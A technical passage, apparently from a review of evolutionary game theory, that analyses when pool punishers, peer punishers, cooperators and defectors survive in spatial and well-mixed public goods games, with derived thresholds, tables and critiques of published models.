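The formula applies to regular graphs, networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, k. The square lattice is one, with k = 4.

It also assumes weak selection, which means that payoffs barely affect whom players copy. In the imitation rule, s is then close to zero. If a neighbour earns 3 more than a player, the player copies that neighbour with a probability of 50.75 per cent when s = 0.01, and 99.8 per cent when s = 2, the value in the lattice simulations. The usual justification for weak selection is that many things besides the game influence what people do.

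The third simplification, pair approximation, tracks how common each strategy is and how often each pair of strategies is found side by side. It leaves out larger patterns, such as the shape of a cluster.

Players who copy their neighbours come to resemble them, even if payoffs play no part. Under weak selection this resemblance develops much faster than the strategies' overall shares change. If a strategy has a share x of the population, one of its players finds the same strategy in a given neighbour with probability

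1/(k − 1) + x(k − 2)/(k − 1).

With k = 4, even a very rare strategy therefore makes up a third of its own players' neighbours.

Under these assumptions, a strategy spreads if its players earn more on average than their neighbours, rather than more than the population average, as in a well-mixed population.

### Where the threshold comes from

The paper's main example uses r = 3, c = 1, g = 0.7 and k = 4. Suppose that a few pool punishers appear among defectors and there are no cooperators. The model's assumptions give these average payoffs, added up over five games:

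| Player | b = 1.2 | b = 2.75 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool punisher | −3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Its defecting neighbours (two-thirds of the total) | −0.6 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| Its punishing neighbours (one-third) | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| All its neighbours | −1.0 | −3.1 | −6.1 |
| Defectors far from any punisher | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pool punishers lose money whatever the size of the fine, and nearly all defectors do better than they do. At a fine of 5, punishers still spread because the fines fall on the players they compete with, and the defectors who do better are too far away for anyone near a punisher to copy.

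A punisher and its defecting neighbour always share two games, one centred on each of them. While punishers are rare, the neighbour's other games almost never contain one, so the neighbour pays 2b in fines. In each of its k + 1 games, the punisher pays c + g and gets back rc/(k + 1) from its own contribution. In the example, its net cost is 1.1 per game, or 5.5 over all five games.

The contributions of other players cancel out. A punisher receives 2.4 from them on average, and so do its neighbours. Punishers therefore spread if 2b exceeds their net cost over all their games, which gives the threshold

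**b\* = ((k + 1)/2)(c − rc/(k + 1) + g).**

In the example, b\* is 2.75. Larger groups need a heavier fine, because a punisher pays the cost of punishment in more games but can still count on sharing only two of them with each neighbour. With nine neighbours and groups of ten, b\* would be 7.

In a very large well-mixed population, a rare punisher competes with all defectors, and its fines hardly change their average payoff, so no finite fine lets punishers spread.

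Above b\*, a few punishers on a graph can increase in number on average. Under weak selection, a single punisher still often disappears by chance, because its neighbours copy it only slightly more often than it copies them.

### Structure helps at heavy fines and hurts at mild ones

When punishers are more common, a defector next to one may also pay fines in its other games. According to Wang and colleagues' equations, punishers gain on defectors when b exceeds 1.1 divided by the fraction of games in which the defectors they compete with pay a fine. The next table compares this fraction for defectors with a punisher next to them on the graph and for all defectors in the well-mixed population.

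| Share of pool punishers | Games with a fine, well-mixed | Games with a fine, graph | Fine needed, well-mixed | Fine needed, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0% | 40% | No fine is enough | 2.75 |
| 10% | 34% | 54% | 3.20 | 2.02 |
| 29% | 75% | 75% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 94% | 88% | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Close to 100% | 100% | 99% | 1.10 | 1.11 |

At a fine of 5, punishers need a share of about 6 per cent to displace defectors in a well-mixed population, but no minimum share on the graph. At a fine of 1.2, they need a larger share on the graph (58 per cent) than in a well-mixed population (46 per cent). The two populations are equally favourable to punishers at a fine of about 1.47.

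Spatial structure hurts punishers at mild fines because defectors cluster too. When half the players are punishers, two-thirds of a defector's neighbours are defectors, so more of its games contain no punisher than in a well-mixed population. Clustering also puts several punishers into the same group, where all but one are redundant because the fine is flat.

These comparisons leave out cooperators. If some are present at the start, everyone in the well-mixed population ends up defecting, whatever the fine. The same happens on the graph if the fine is below b\*. Above b\*, no strategy on the graph is stable even when everyone uses it, and the three strategies replace one another in the same cycle as on the lattice.

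### Why plain cooperators gain nothing

Without punishment, structure makes no difference in this model. Cooperators spread only if r exceeds the group size k + 1, as in a well-mixed population. Rare cooperators receive 2.4 from other contributors, but their neighbours also receive 2.4, so the benefit cancels as before, and the cooperators still lose a net 2 on their own five contributions.

The result depends on the update rule, under which a player compares itself directly with a neighbour. Wang and colleagues see this rule as an advantage, because any difference between the graph and the well-mixed population must then come from the punishers. Under other rules, structure can help cooperators by itself, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the punishers.

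Weak selection also matters here. Players on the simulated square lattice used the same rule but responded strongly to payoffs, and cooperators survived without punishers when r exceeded 3.74.

### Peer punishers need a heavier fine but can remove defectors

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* applies the same method to peer punishers, whose fines add up within a group. If each fine costs the punisher an amount a, rare peer punishers can spread among defectors when b exceeds

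((k + 1)/3)(c − rc/(k + 1) + ka) − a.

With a = 0.7 and the other values as before, this is 4.63, well above the 2.75 for pool punishers. A rare peer punisher imposes 16 fines on average over its five games, at a total cost of 11.2, while a pool punisher pays only 3.5 in fees. This difference outweighs the advantage that a defecting neighbour pays three fines on average under peer punishment instead of two, because other peer punishers in the same group also fine it.

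At fines between 2.75 and 4.63, a few pool punishers can therefore spread among defectors, while a few peer punishers cannot. Above 4.63, peer punishers eliminate the defectors and form a mixture with cooperators that changes only by drift. At a fine of 5, this mixture can resist new defectors as long as peer punishers make up at least 2.4 per cent of it. Pool punishers cannot end the cycle this way, because they still pay their fee after the defectors are gone.

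In a well-mixed population, peer punishers face a barrier at every fine, as pool punishers do. At a fine of 5, peer punishers need a starting share of 14 per cent to displace defectors.

### Does the cycle settle down?

Wang and colleagues do not examine whether, above b\*, the strategies' shares settle. Their supplement lists four equilibria: the three uniform populations and a mixture of defectors and pool punishers that disappears above b\*. The equations also have an equilibrium with all three strategies, which at a fine of 5 consists of about 60 per cent cooperators, 37 per cent defectors and 3 per cent pool punishers.

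This equilibrium is unstable. A population that starts close to it moves away in widening loops, and the shares swing ever closer to 0 and 100 per cent. The growth rates of rare strategies show why the loops keep widening. At a fine of 5, leaving out a factor common to all of them, they are:

| Nearly everyone is a | Strategy that grows | Strategy that shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | Pool punishers, at 0.9 | Cooperators, at 0.4 |
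| Pool punisher | Cooperators, at 0.7 | Defectors, at 3.86 |
| Cooperator | Defectors, at 0.4 | Pool punishers, at 0.7 |

In each cycle, every strategy shrinks for a time while rare and then recovers. The product of the three rates of decline divided by the product of the three rates of growth is 4.3. Because this ratio is greater than 1, strategies become rarer in each cycle than in the last, and each cycle eventually takes about 4.3 times as long as the one before.

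A different fine would not stop this. The rates of 0.4 and 0.7 cancel, so the ratio depends only on how fast defectors decline among punishers and how fast punishers grow among defectors. Defectors pay fines in 99 per cent of their games when they are declining among punishers and in 40 per cent when punishers are growing among them, so defectors decline faster than punishers grow for every fine above b\*.

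In a finite population, some strategy's share eventually falls below one player's share, and that strategy dies out. Which strategy dies out first determines the outcome, as it does in the fixation range on the lattice.

If players occasionally try a strategy at random, a fine above b\* gives new pool punishers a chance of spreading among defectors, even when nobody can opt out of the game. It does not guarantee that the punishers persist.

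The simulated lattices are more stable than these equations predict. Szolnoki and colleagues saw these growing swings only in a limited range of fines and fees, because outside that range different parts of a large lattice were out of phase. Pair approximation cannot capture this because it uses one set of shares for the entire graph.

### How well the formula matches the simulations

Wang and colleagues compared their results with the simulated diagrams for r = 2 and r = 3.5 and found that they agreed qualitatively. In both, defectors win if the fine is low and the fee is high, and all three strategies cycle if the fine is high and the fee is low. The numbers differ considerably, as the next table shows. Its last row is for r = 3.8, which they did not compare.

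| r | Fee g | Threshold b\* from the formula | Result on the simulated lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.525 | The cycle begins between 0.6 and 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.75 | The cycle is already stable at 0.79 |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.75 | The simple cycle begins at 1.30 |
| 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | Heavy fines eliminate the punishers |

In the first three cases, the formula overestimates the fine that punishers need. When players respond strongly to payoffs, punishers form compact clusters, and a defector facing a straight border pays fines in four of its five games. The formula assumes the looser clusters that arise from copying alone, where a defector next to a rare punisher pays fines in only two games. A fee increase of 0.1 therefore raises the formula's threshold by 0.25, but it raises the fine at the boundary between defectors and punishers on the low-noise lattice by only 0.125.

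The formula also does not predict several of the simulated outcomes. It gives no stable mixture of defectors and punishers, no alliance between them, and no range of fines in which punishers win outright when cooperators are present at the start. With cooperators present at the start, it predicts universal defection for fines just below b\*. Wang and colleagues liken this range to the fixation region in the simulations, but punishers sometimes win in that region.

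Some of the error may come from pair approximation itself. Strictly, the method requires a graph without triangles, so no two neighbours of a player can be neighbours of each other. The square lattice has no triangles, but it has many loops of four players, which the method also ignores. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, tested a similar approximation under a different update rule. It agreed with simulations on rings and random regular graphs but differed systematically from them on other graphs.

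At r = 3.8, the formula predicts that pool punishers can return at any fine above 0.85. It cannot reproduce their disappearance from the lattice, because under weak selection cooperators always lose to defectors when r is below 5. Punishers in the formula therefore only have to invade a population of defectors, but on the lattice they also have to compete with cooperators who can survive without them.

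## Why the reach of the fine decides whether space helps

On the square lattice and in the weak-selection formula, pool punishers can survive without a fine on cooperators. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, used the same lattice, groups of five and imitation rule, but found that pool punishment lasts only if the fund also fines cooperators heavily enough to eliminate them. The results don't conflict, because the two lattice models differ in whom a fine can reach.

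### A fund that covers the whole population

In the model of Szolnoki and colleagues, a defector pays a fine only in games that include a pool punisher. Perc's fund works like a national authority, charging every defector b and every cooperator δb, whoever their neighbours are. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, lets the fund treat cooperators more leniently because they contribute to the project. Every pool punisher pays the fee g.

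The units also differ. Perc spreads each fee and fine over a player's five games, while players in the earlier model pay the full amounts in every game, so a fee of 1 in Perc's model corresponds to a fee of 0.2 in the earlier one.

Let S be what a player receives from the projects in its five games. With a contribution of 1 per game, the total payoffs are:

- pool punisher: S − 5 − g
- cooperator: S − 5 − δb
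- defector: S − b

A punisher and a cooperator in the same place would receive the same S, so

punisher's payoff − cooperator's payoff = δb − g.

Whoever their neighbours are, punishers do better than cooperators if the fine on cooperators (δb) exceeds the fee (g), and worse if it is smaller. The two do equally well when δb = g.

The simulations follow this line exactly. With r = 4.0, g = 1 and δ = 0.5, the line puts the change at a fine of 2.0. At a fine of 1.99, cooperators eliminated the punishers and then coexisted with defectors, while at 2.01 punishers eliminated the cooperators and coexisted with defectors. When the fund fined cooperators as heavily as defectors (δ = 1), the change came at a fine of 1.0.

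At 1.99, a cooperator earns only 0.005 more than a punisher in the same place. If the two compare payoffs, the punisher switches with a probability of 50.25 per cent and the cooperator with 49.75 per cent. Such a small advantage can decide the outcome because it favours the same strategy everywhere and in every round. The simulated lattices for 1.99 and 2.01 looked alike after 100 rounds, had begun to diverge after 1,000, and had each settled by 10,000.

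### Why defectors survive on both sides of the line

Imitation depends only on payoff differences, so adding b to all three payoffs does not affect it. After this shift, defectors pay no fine, and contributing costs a punisher 5 + g − b and a cooperator 5 + δb − b, instead of the usual 5. Each kind of contributor is in effect playing a public goods game without punishment, with a lower cost of contributing.

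Both costs are 4 at the jump. Cutting the cost from 5 to 4 has about the same effect as raising r from 4.0 to 5.0, except that it slightly increases the relative noise. Without punishment, contributors and defectors coexist when r is between 3.74 and 5.49, so at 5.0 defectors remain whichever type of contributor wins.

If the fund doesn't fine cooperators (δ = 0), then by the same calculation contributing costs a cooperator 5 − b and a punisher 5 − b + g. A heavier fine helps both equally, so punishers stay g behind and always lose to cooperators, as they do in the standard well-mixed models.

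The model is less realistic once the punishers have died out, because Perc's fund continues to fine people when nobody contributes to it. As Perc points out, this makes no difference if cooperators and defectors pay equal fines. But with δ = 0.5, defectors still pay more than cooperators, and in the simulations a heavier fine helps cooperators survive even where there are no punishers left. At r = 3.5 and a fine of 1.99, for example, cooperators would survive because of a fund that nobody pays for, and they would die out if the fines stopped when the contributions did.

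### Free protection for cooperators

Under the local fine of Szolnoki and colleagues, each punisher along a straight border pays five fees, and each defector facing the punishers pays four fines. Relative to the defectors they face, punishers therefore do better than cooperators would by 4b − 5g, where b is the fine and g is the fee per game. This advantage is 2.66 when b = 0.79 and g = 0.1. Under a population-wide fine, defectors pay the same amount whichever contributors they face, so punishers do worse than cooperators by the 0.5 they pay in fees.

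A local fine thus gives punishers something in return for the fee by weakening the defectors who threaten their cluster. Only cooperators next to the punishers share this benefit. A population-wide fine protects every cluster equally, so cooperators everywhere are protected without paying the fee.

A local fine isn't enough on its own. The standard well-mixed models also require a punisher in the group, and punishers lose there because everyone meets the same mixture of co-players. For a fund that doesn't fine cooperators, and whose fees have no other effect, the outcomes are:

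| Population | Fine requires a punisher in the group | Fine falls on every defector |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Cooperators displace punishers | Cooperators displace punishers |
| Lattice | Punishers can survive at some values of r, fee and fine | Cooperators displace punishers |

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* also uses a local fine, which is why punishers can spread on a graph in its model.

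### Does spatial structure solve the problem in Perc's model?

Perc derives the line between winners and losers by equating two payoffs, calls it a "well-mixed approximation", and finds that the lattice reproduces it. Because the line is the same with and without a lattice, it is the fine on cooperators that defeats them, not the lattice. That fine is an additional assumption, so the result doesn't support Perc's claim that "the spatial structure can resolve the second-order free-rider problem" without additional assumptions.

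In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, which has no spatial structure, punishers likewise resist cooperators only if the fine on cooperators exceeds the fee.

Space does help punishers survive against defectors at lower fines, but it also lets defectors survive at some fines that would eliminate them from a well-mixed population. With r = 3.4 and a fee of 1, punishers in a well-mixed population would earn more than defectors only at fines above 2.6, and would then take over completely. On the lattice, the benchmarks of 3.74 and 5.49 imply that punishers can survive at fines above about 1.5 but need a fine of about 2.9 to eliminate defectors. These estimates again ignore the small change in relative noise. At r = 4.0 and a fine of 2.01, punishers would take over a well-mixed population, but on the lattice they coexist with defectors.

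### Can the fund pay for its fines?

A population-wide fund has a single account, so Perc could check whether the fees cover the fines. If ρ_P, ρ_C and ρ_D are the shares of punishers, cooperators and defectors, the balance per player is

gρ_P − b(δρ_C + ρ_D).

The fund takes in g from each punisher and spends b on fining each defector and δb on fining each cooperator. Perc calls punishment sustainable if the balance is zero or positive. If some punishers survive but the balance is negative, punishment is only "conditionally sustainable", and the fund would need loans or political influence to continue.

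Without cooperators, ρ_P equals 1 − ρ_D, and the balance is not negative as long as

ρ_D ≤ g/(g + b).

With a fee of 1 and a fine of 2.01, the fund has enough money to fine defectors as long as they make up no more than 33 per cent of the population. A heavier fine lowers this limit (to 20 per cent at a fine of 4) but also reduces the number of defectors.

Perc reports that the fund can still balance when up to half of the lattice consists of defectors. The formula gives a limit of one half only when the fine is as small as the fee. Punishers then do as well as cooperators who pay the full fine, and with a smaller fine they do worse. At r = 3.4, the value used in the accompanying diagram, punishers probably can't survive at fines below about 1.5, where the limit is 40 per cent.

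Perc contrasts this tolerance for defectors with the effect of cooperators, even a minute fraction of whom "precludes sustainable institutionalized punishment". This is true of the states in which the simulations end, because away from the dividing line either the punishers or the cooperators disappear, so a population that still has cooperators in the end has no one paying into the fund. The reason is not that cooperators are expensive to fine. With a fee of 1, a fine of 2 and δ = 0.5, a population of 85 per cent punishers, 5 per cent cooperators and 10 per cent defectors would leave the fund with a surplus of 0.6 per player, but such a mixture doesn't last in this model.

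The balance also does not affect what players do. The fund imposes its fines in full even when it is bankrupt, and Perc calculates the balance from the final shares. So the requirement to eliminate cooperators comes from δb = g and would be the same if the balance were never calculated.

Another questionable assumption is that a fine of b costs the fund b. A court normally spends less on collecting a fine than the offender loses, and it may keep the money. In the Castellón irrigation district, fines helped pay for enforcement. If imposing a fine cost less than b, the fund could cover fines on more defectors.

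Szolnoki and colleagues set no budget for punishment. In their model, one punisher's fee of 0.1 in a group of five can pay for fines of 0.79 on each of four defectors, 3.16 altogether. Under Perc's accounting, the fees would have to cover the fines. Along a straight border, each defector in the front row pays four fines and the one behind it pays one, so the fines total 5 × 0.79 = 3.95 for each player along the border. Each punisher pays 0.5 in fees over its five games, so the patch of punishers would have to be about eight rows deep behind each border. With a fee of 0.01 and a fine of 0.7, it would have to be 70 rows deep. The survival of punishers without second-order fines therefore depends on enforcement that costs much less than the fines it imposes, or on money from elsewhere.

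### Local and population-wide funds without a lattice

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, compared the two kinds of fund directly in a well-mixed population. With climate agreements in mind, they used a different game, the collective-risk dilemma. Players keep their remaining money if enough members of their group contribute. If too few do, everyone in the group loses theirs with a certain probability, called the risk.

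In the main example, 100 players meet in groups of four, and a group succeeds if three members contribute a tenth of their endowment. Punishers also pay a fee of 0.03 towards a fine of 0.3 on defectors. A local fund operates in any group where at least a quarter of the members, here one player, pay the fee. The global fund needs payments from a quarter of the population, 25 players, and then fines every defector. Neither fund fines cooperators, who contribute but do not pay the fee.

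| Risk of losing everything | Groups that succeed with a global fund | Groups that succeed with local funds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At high risk, most groups succeed without any fund, so a fund can improve little. At low risk, the global fund almost never starts operating. Punishers who appear in a population of defectors pay into a fund that has no effect until there are 25 of them. If they reach that number, they soon drive out the defectors, but cooperators then gradually replace them and the fund closes again.

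Local funds have no such all-or-nothing threshold. With 10 punishers among the 100 players, a defector meets at least one of them and pays a fine in 28 per cent of its games, while a global fund would not yet exist. The population can settle into a state with many cooperators and just enough punishers to keep defectors from spreading.

Local funds do well here because even a few punishers are useful, whereas on the lattice local funds also give punishers an advantage over cooperators elsewhere. In this example a cooperator earns 0.03 more than a punisher under either fund, and Vasconcelos and colleagues state that neither fund is robust to free-riding. The problem is milder here because the fee is so small that a punisher who looks at a cooperator has only a 54 per cent chance of switching, and because one update in a hundred is a random change of strategy, which brings in new punishers.

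*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from some of the same researchers, gives local funds a budget. Players in groups of eight can each pay a fee of 0.03 into a local institution, which needs at least two payers. The payers vote on whether to use twice the money collected to fine defectors or to reward contributors. If there are two payers and both want fines, the fund can impose fines totalling 0.12. A lone defector then loses 0.12, more than the 0.1 it saved by not contributing, but two defectors lose only 0.06 each.

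The model is well-mixed and doesn't fine cooperators. Without institutions, the risk had to reach 75.5 per cent for about half the groups to succeed. Local funds that could only punish lowered this threshold to 69.5 per cent, and those that voted lowered it to 64 per cent. Most players still don't pay into the funds. In one cooperative state of 70 players, Garrido and colleagues counted 52 cooperators, 7 rewarders, 6 punishers and 5 defectors. Only the rewarders and punishers pay, so a little under half of randomly drawn groups would contain the two payers needed.

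### Changing who pays, where and when

Most recent models of selective enforcement use peer punishers, so they bear on pool punishment only by analogy. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest analogy. It places cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and peer rewarders on a square lattice and adds an outside institution that rewards or fines every player with a given strategy, regardless of their neighbours. The players don't pay for this institution, so it can't lose its funding.

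When the institution fined all defectors, plain cooperators survived over a wide area of the diagram, including areas where punishing was too costly for peer punishers to survive. A population-wide fine gives cooperators the same protection in Perc's model, without their bearing the cost of punishment. When the institution instead rewarded only the peer punishers, cooperators died out and punishers coexisted with defectors in much of the diagram.

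A reward for punishers works like a fine on cooperators. In Nguyen and colleagues' equations for a well-mixed population, a peer punisher earns θ − εy more than a cooperator, where θ is the reward, ε the cost of punishing a defector and y the share of defectors. With a reward of 1 and any cost below 1, the punisher always earns more. On the lattice, defectors survived in every outcome under both the reward and the fine.

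Punishers can also fine more heavily in some groups than in others. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) again models peer punishers on a lattice. Some of them double both the fine and its cost in groups where at least half the members contribute or, in a second version, where fewer than half do. With r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4 per fine, defectors stopped dominating at a basic fine of about 0.46 in the first version and 0.54 in the second.

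The difference comes from where punishers spend their money. A punisher alone in a group with four defectors pays 1.6 under the first rule and 3.2 under the second, with little chance of winning that group over. Under the first rule, the heavier fines are reserved for the edges of cooperative clusters. The paper's abstract describes the 15 per cent saving as an advantage over uniform fines, but the two thresholds are for one selective rule and its opposite. Lee and colleagues also do not fine cooperators.

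Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, divided a well-mixed population into two camps whose cooperators fine only the other camp's defectors. Cooperation could last if the two camps punished equally hard. If one camp punished the other's defectors less, cooperation suffered in both. A gap in the reach of the fine can therefore also harm cooperation outside that gap. But every cooperator in this model is a peer punisher, so it has no second-order free-riders and can't be used to test whether they would take over.

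Only one line of recent work changes when players pay into a pool. Ohdaira (2022), in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, placed 1,000 players on a ring, each with four neighbours. A punisher pays the fee only when it earns less than its neighbours' average, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to pay. If it earns 1.6 and its neighbours average 2, it pays with a probability of 0.4/1.6, or 25 per cent.

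With an ordinary fee of 0.3 and a fine of 1 for each punisher in the group, cooperators took over almost the whole ring. Local fines and local imitation weren't enough to sustain the fund, just as they aren't at some fees and fines on the square lattice. With the conditional fee, the two coexisted on the ring, with punishers in the majority. On a ring with randomly rearranged links, punishers and cooperators were about equally common.

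With the conditional fee, pool punishers no longer go on paying after the defectors have gone, which removes their main handicap. This makes them more like peer punishers, who coexisted with cooperators in about equal numbers on the regular ring. Ohdaira argues that the larger number of punishers would make the population more resistant to new defectors. The conditional fee helps less on networks where a few players have very many links. Ohdaira expects punishers and cooperators to win about equally often there under all three forms of punishment, with the winner depending on which strategy the best-connected player has once the defectors are gone.

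*Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference* (Ohdaira, 2026) extends the conditional rule so that cooperators, defectors and non-participants can all punish others. Cooperators always gained the advantage, even though the other two groups could punish them. As in the model with two camps, there is no separate strategy of contributing but leaving the punishment to others.

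## When peer punishers compete with the fund on a lattice

The lattice models above contain pool punishers or peer punishers, but never both. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó put the two on the same square lattice, together with cooperators and defectors, in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011). Everyone has to play, and nobody pays a fine for failing to punish. The model keeps the groups of five, the imitation rule and the flat pool fine b from the earlier model of Szolnoki and colleagues, which had no peer punishers.

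### Peer punishers as free-riders on the fund

A peer punisher pays to fine defectors itself but contributes nothing to the fund. If its group contains a pool punisher, the fund also fines every defector in the group. Like a cooperator, the peer punisher benefits from the fund's fines without contributing, so it is a second-order free-rider on the fund. Cooperators free-ride on both kinds of punisher.

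How much a peer punisher saves depends on what it pays to impose fines, and Szolnoki and colleagues studied two extremes. Under "hard" peer punishment, a peer punisher pays the full g for each defector in each game and imposes the full b. Under "weak" peer punishment, both amounts are divided by N − 1 = 4. *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) had used the weak version on a lattice without a fund.

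Over its five games, a pool punisher pays 5g. A hard peer punisher pays less than that if it meets fewer than five defectors, counting a defector once for each game they share. A weak peer punisher also pays less, unless all its co-players defect, in which case it pays the same.

The next table follows from these rules. Each cell gives what a punisher pays, followed by the total fine that the defector next to it receives from all punishers.

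| Arrangement | Pool | Hard peer | Weak peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One punisher alone among defectors | 5g, 2b | 20g, 2b | 5g, 0.5b |
| Straight border between punishers and defectors | 5g, 4b | 7g, 7b | 1.75g, 1.75b |
| One defector alone among punishers | 5g, 5b | 2g, 20b | 0.5g, 5b |

Compared with weak peer punishment, the fund is most useful where punishers are scarce, because a single payer imposes the full fine.

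### Hard peer punishment eliminates the fund

In the hard limit, pool punishers died out at all three values of r that Szolnoki and colleagues studied (2, 3.5 and 3.8). Payoffs at the border with defectors may explain why. Measured relative to the payoff of the defector it faces, a peer punisher's advantage over a cooperator is 7b − 7g, and a pool punisher's is 4b − 5g. The peer punisher's advantage is larger whenever b exceeds two-thirds of g. Away from the border, the peer punisher pays nothing for punishment, while the pool punisher still pays 5g. Only a punisher alone among defectors would do better as a pool punisher, and it would soon die out either way.

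At r = 3.8, cooperators and defectors share the lattice when the fine is low. As the fine rises, peer punishers suddenly replace the cooperators. If punishing costs less than 0.21, the punishers coexist with defectors at first and eliminate them at higher fines. If it costs more, the defectors disappear along with the cooperators. The pattern at r = 3.5 is similar, except that only defectors survive at the lowest fines.

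At r = 2, expensive peer punishment runs into trouble with its own free-riders. With a cost of 0.8 per fine, peer punishers gain ground on defectors once the fine exceeds 0.997. (Payoffs along straight and stepped borders put this threshold between 0.89 and 1.10.) Yet defectors still win at fines of up to 1.48, because cooperators spread along the border between the other two. Take a fine of 1.5:

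| Who stands along a straight border | Front-row contributor's payoff | Facing defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | −3.4 | −7.7 |
| One row of cooperators, with peer punishers behind | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Two or more rows of cooperators | 2.2 | 2.8 |

A front-row punisher that stops punishing gains 5.6, so cooperators quickly form a layer one player thick between punishers and defectors. Punishers behind this layer still impose one fine on each defector in front of it, which is enough to stop defectors from advancing. Where the layer is thicker, punishers can't fine those defectors, and the defectors break through.

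At fines between 1.48 and 2.10, these breakthroughs balance the punishers' advances, and all three strategies coexist. Below 1.48, cooperators line the entire border and help defectors overrun the peer punishers, and then the cooperators die out too. A few peer punishers sometimes outlasted the cooperators and took over the lattice, more often on large lattices than on small ones, but a single cooperator placed on their border could reverse this.

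Peer punishers win outright above 2.10. When punishment costs less than 0.59, a heavy fine eliminates defectors and pool punishers, leaving a mix of peer punishers and cooperators with equal earnings. Szolnoki and colleagues count this as a victory for the peer punishers because even very rare new defectors bias the drift towards them.

### Weak peer punishment leaves room for a cheap fund

Since weak peer punishers never pay more than pool punishers and also benefit from the fund's fines, one might expect them to displace the fund even more easily. At r = 3.8 they do so if g is above 0.0253, and the population then develops as if the fund had never existed. Below that, pool punishers can survive. With g = 0.005, the survivors change as follows when the fine rises:

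1. Cooperators and defectors.
2. Peer punishers and defectors.
3. Pool punishers and defectors.
4. Both kinds of punisher and defectors.
5. Peer punishers and defectors.
6. Only peer punishers.

In the third state, the fund has displaced both groups of second-order free-riders without fining either.

At low fines, the contributors form separate islands surrounded by defectors, and the indirect territorial competition described earlier decides which strategy wins. When the fine is barely larger than g, peer punishers win because they spend less. Along a straight border, pool punishers overtake them once 4b − 5g exceeds 1.75b − 1.75g, which happens when the fine is above 1.44g, or about 0.007 here. The estimate is rough, but it gives the same order of states as the simulations.

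Heavier fines reduce the defectors to narrow strips between clusters of punishers, and the clusters begin to merge. Peer punishers then meet pool punishers directly and, with few defectors nearby to punish, save most of the fee that pool punishers pay. At a fee of g = 0.005, a pool punisher that compares its payoff with a peer punisher's under these conditions has a 51 per cent chance of switching, so peer punishers replace pool punishers slowly. At g = 0.0253 the chance is 56 per cent. This probably explains why pool punishers survive here only when the fee is so low. Without peer punishers, pool punishers at r = 3.8 survived a fee of 0.05 at all but the lowest fines.

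The final outcome also differs. Peer punishers displace the fund, as cooperators did in the earlier model, but they fine defectors themselves, so a heavy enough fine eliminates defectors. The states at r = 3.5 are similar, without the mixture of cooperators and defectors at the start. The fund's collapse does no harm in either case, as long as the free-riders who replace it can hold off defectors on their own.

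### A cycle with two kinds of punisher

At r = 2, weak peer punishers often cannot beat defectors. With g = 0.1, the payoffs along a straight border favour pool punishers over defectors at fines above 0.28, but favour weak peer punishers only above 0.44. At a step in the border, the thresholds are 0.88 for pool punishers and 1.30 for weak peer punishers. In the simulations, peer punishers beat defectors only at fines above 0.978.

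Over a range of fines, therefore, defectors displace peer punishers, peer punishers displace pool punishers, and pool punishers displace defectors. This is cyclic dominance again, with peer punishers in place of cooperators.

At some of these values, the older cycle of defectors, cooperators and pool punishers can also occur. To find out which cycle is more stable, Szolnoki and colleagues let each develop on its own part of an 800 by 800 lattice, with a fine of 0.7 and g = 0.025. When they removed the barrier between the parts, the cycle with peer punishers took over, probably because peer punishers resist defectors better than cooperators do. Along a straight border, punishing improves peer punishers' payoff relative to the defectors' by 1.75(b − g), or 1.18.

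Peer punishers do not always replace cooperators in the cycle. At a fine of 0.8, the older cycle returns when g is 0.1. At somewhat lower values of g, all four strategies coexist, and cooperators make up less than a tenth of the population.

Lattice size matters even more here than in the model without peer punishers. With a fine of 0.78 and g = 0.1, most random starts on a lattice of 25 million players ended with only defectors or only pool punishers, and very few reached the older cycle. Yet that cycle is the stable state. When Szolnoki and colleagues replaced half of a cycling population with peer punishers, the cycle recovered and the peer punishers died out.

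### How two sanctions can leave only defectors

Raising the fine from 0.8 to 1.0 at r = 2 and g = 0.1 takes the population through four states:

1. Defectors, cooperators and pool punishers cycle.
2. Peer punishers join them.
3. Only defectors survive.
4. Above 0.978, only peer punishers survive.

In the third state, a large enough patch of pool punishers could still spread among the defectors. But a single cooperator or peer punisher inside that patch can start a takeover, because neither pays the fee. Once the pool punishers are gone, defectors displace whoever replaced them.

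The earlier rule for rock-paper-scissors games may explain why a heavier fine brings this about. In the cycle with peer punishers, the pool punishers' share depends on how fast defectors displace peer punishers. As the fine approaches 0.978, that rate falls towards zero. If it drops to a tenth of the other two rates, the pool punishers' share falls from a third to about 5 per cent, which puts them at risk of dying out. If they do, defectors still displace the remaining peer punishers, though more slowly.

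In this example, peer punishers mostly harm the fund rather than the reverse, although the paper's abstract describes the two sanctions as cancelling each other's effect. Without peer punishers, the fund would survive in the older cycle, but weak peer punishers cannot beat defectors at fines below 0.978 even when there is no fund.

### What space changes in the well-mixed ranking

In the voluntary well-mixed game, peer punishers prevail if the fund fines only defectors, and pool punishers prevail if it fines everyone who does not pay. The first result largely holds on the lattice, where peer punishers win across most of the range that Szolnoki and colleagues studied. Wherever there are no defectors nearby, peer punishers still earn 5g more than pool punishers. The exceptions occur only when peer punishment is weak and the fee is low. In those cases, the fund has an advantage only because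 its fines weaken nearby defectors more than weak peer fines do.

Space also removes the need for an opt-out, because a patch of punishers of either kind can expand into the defectors' territory.

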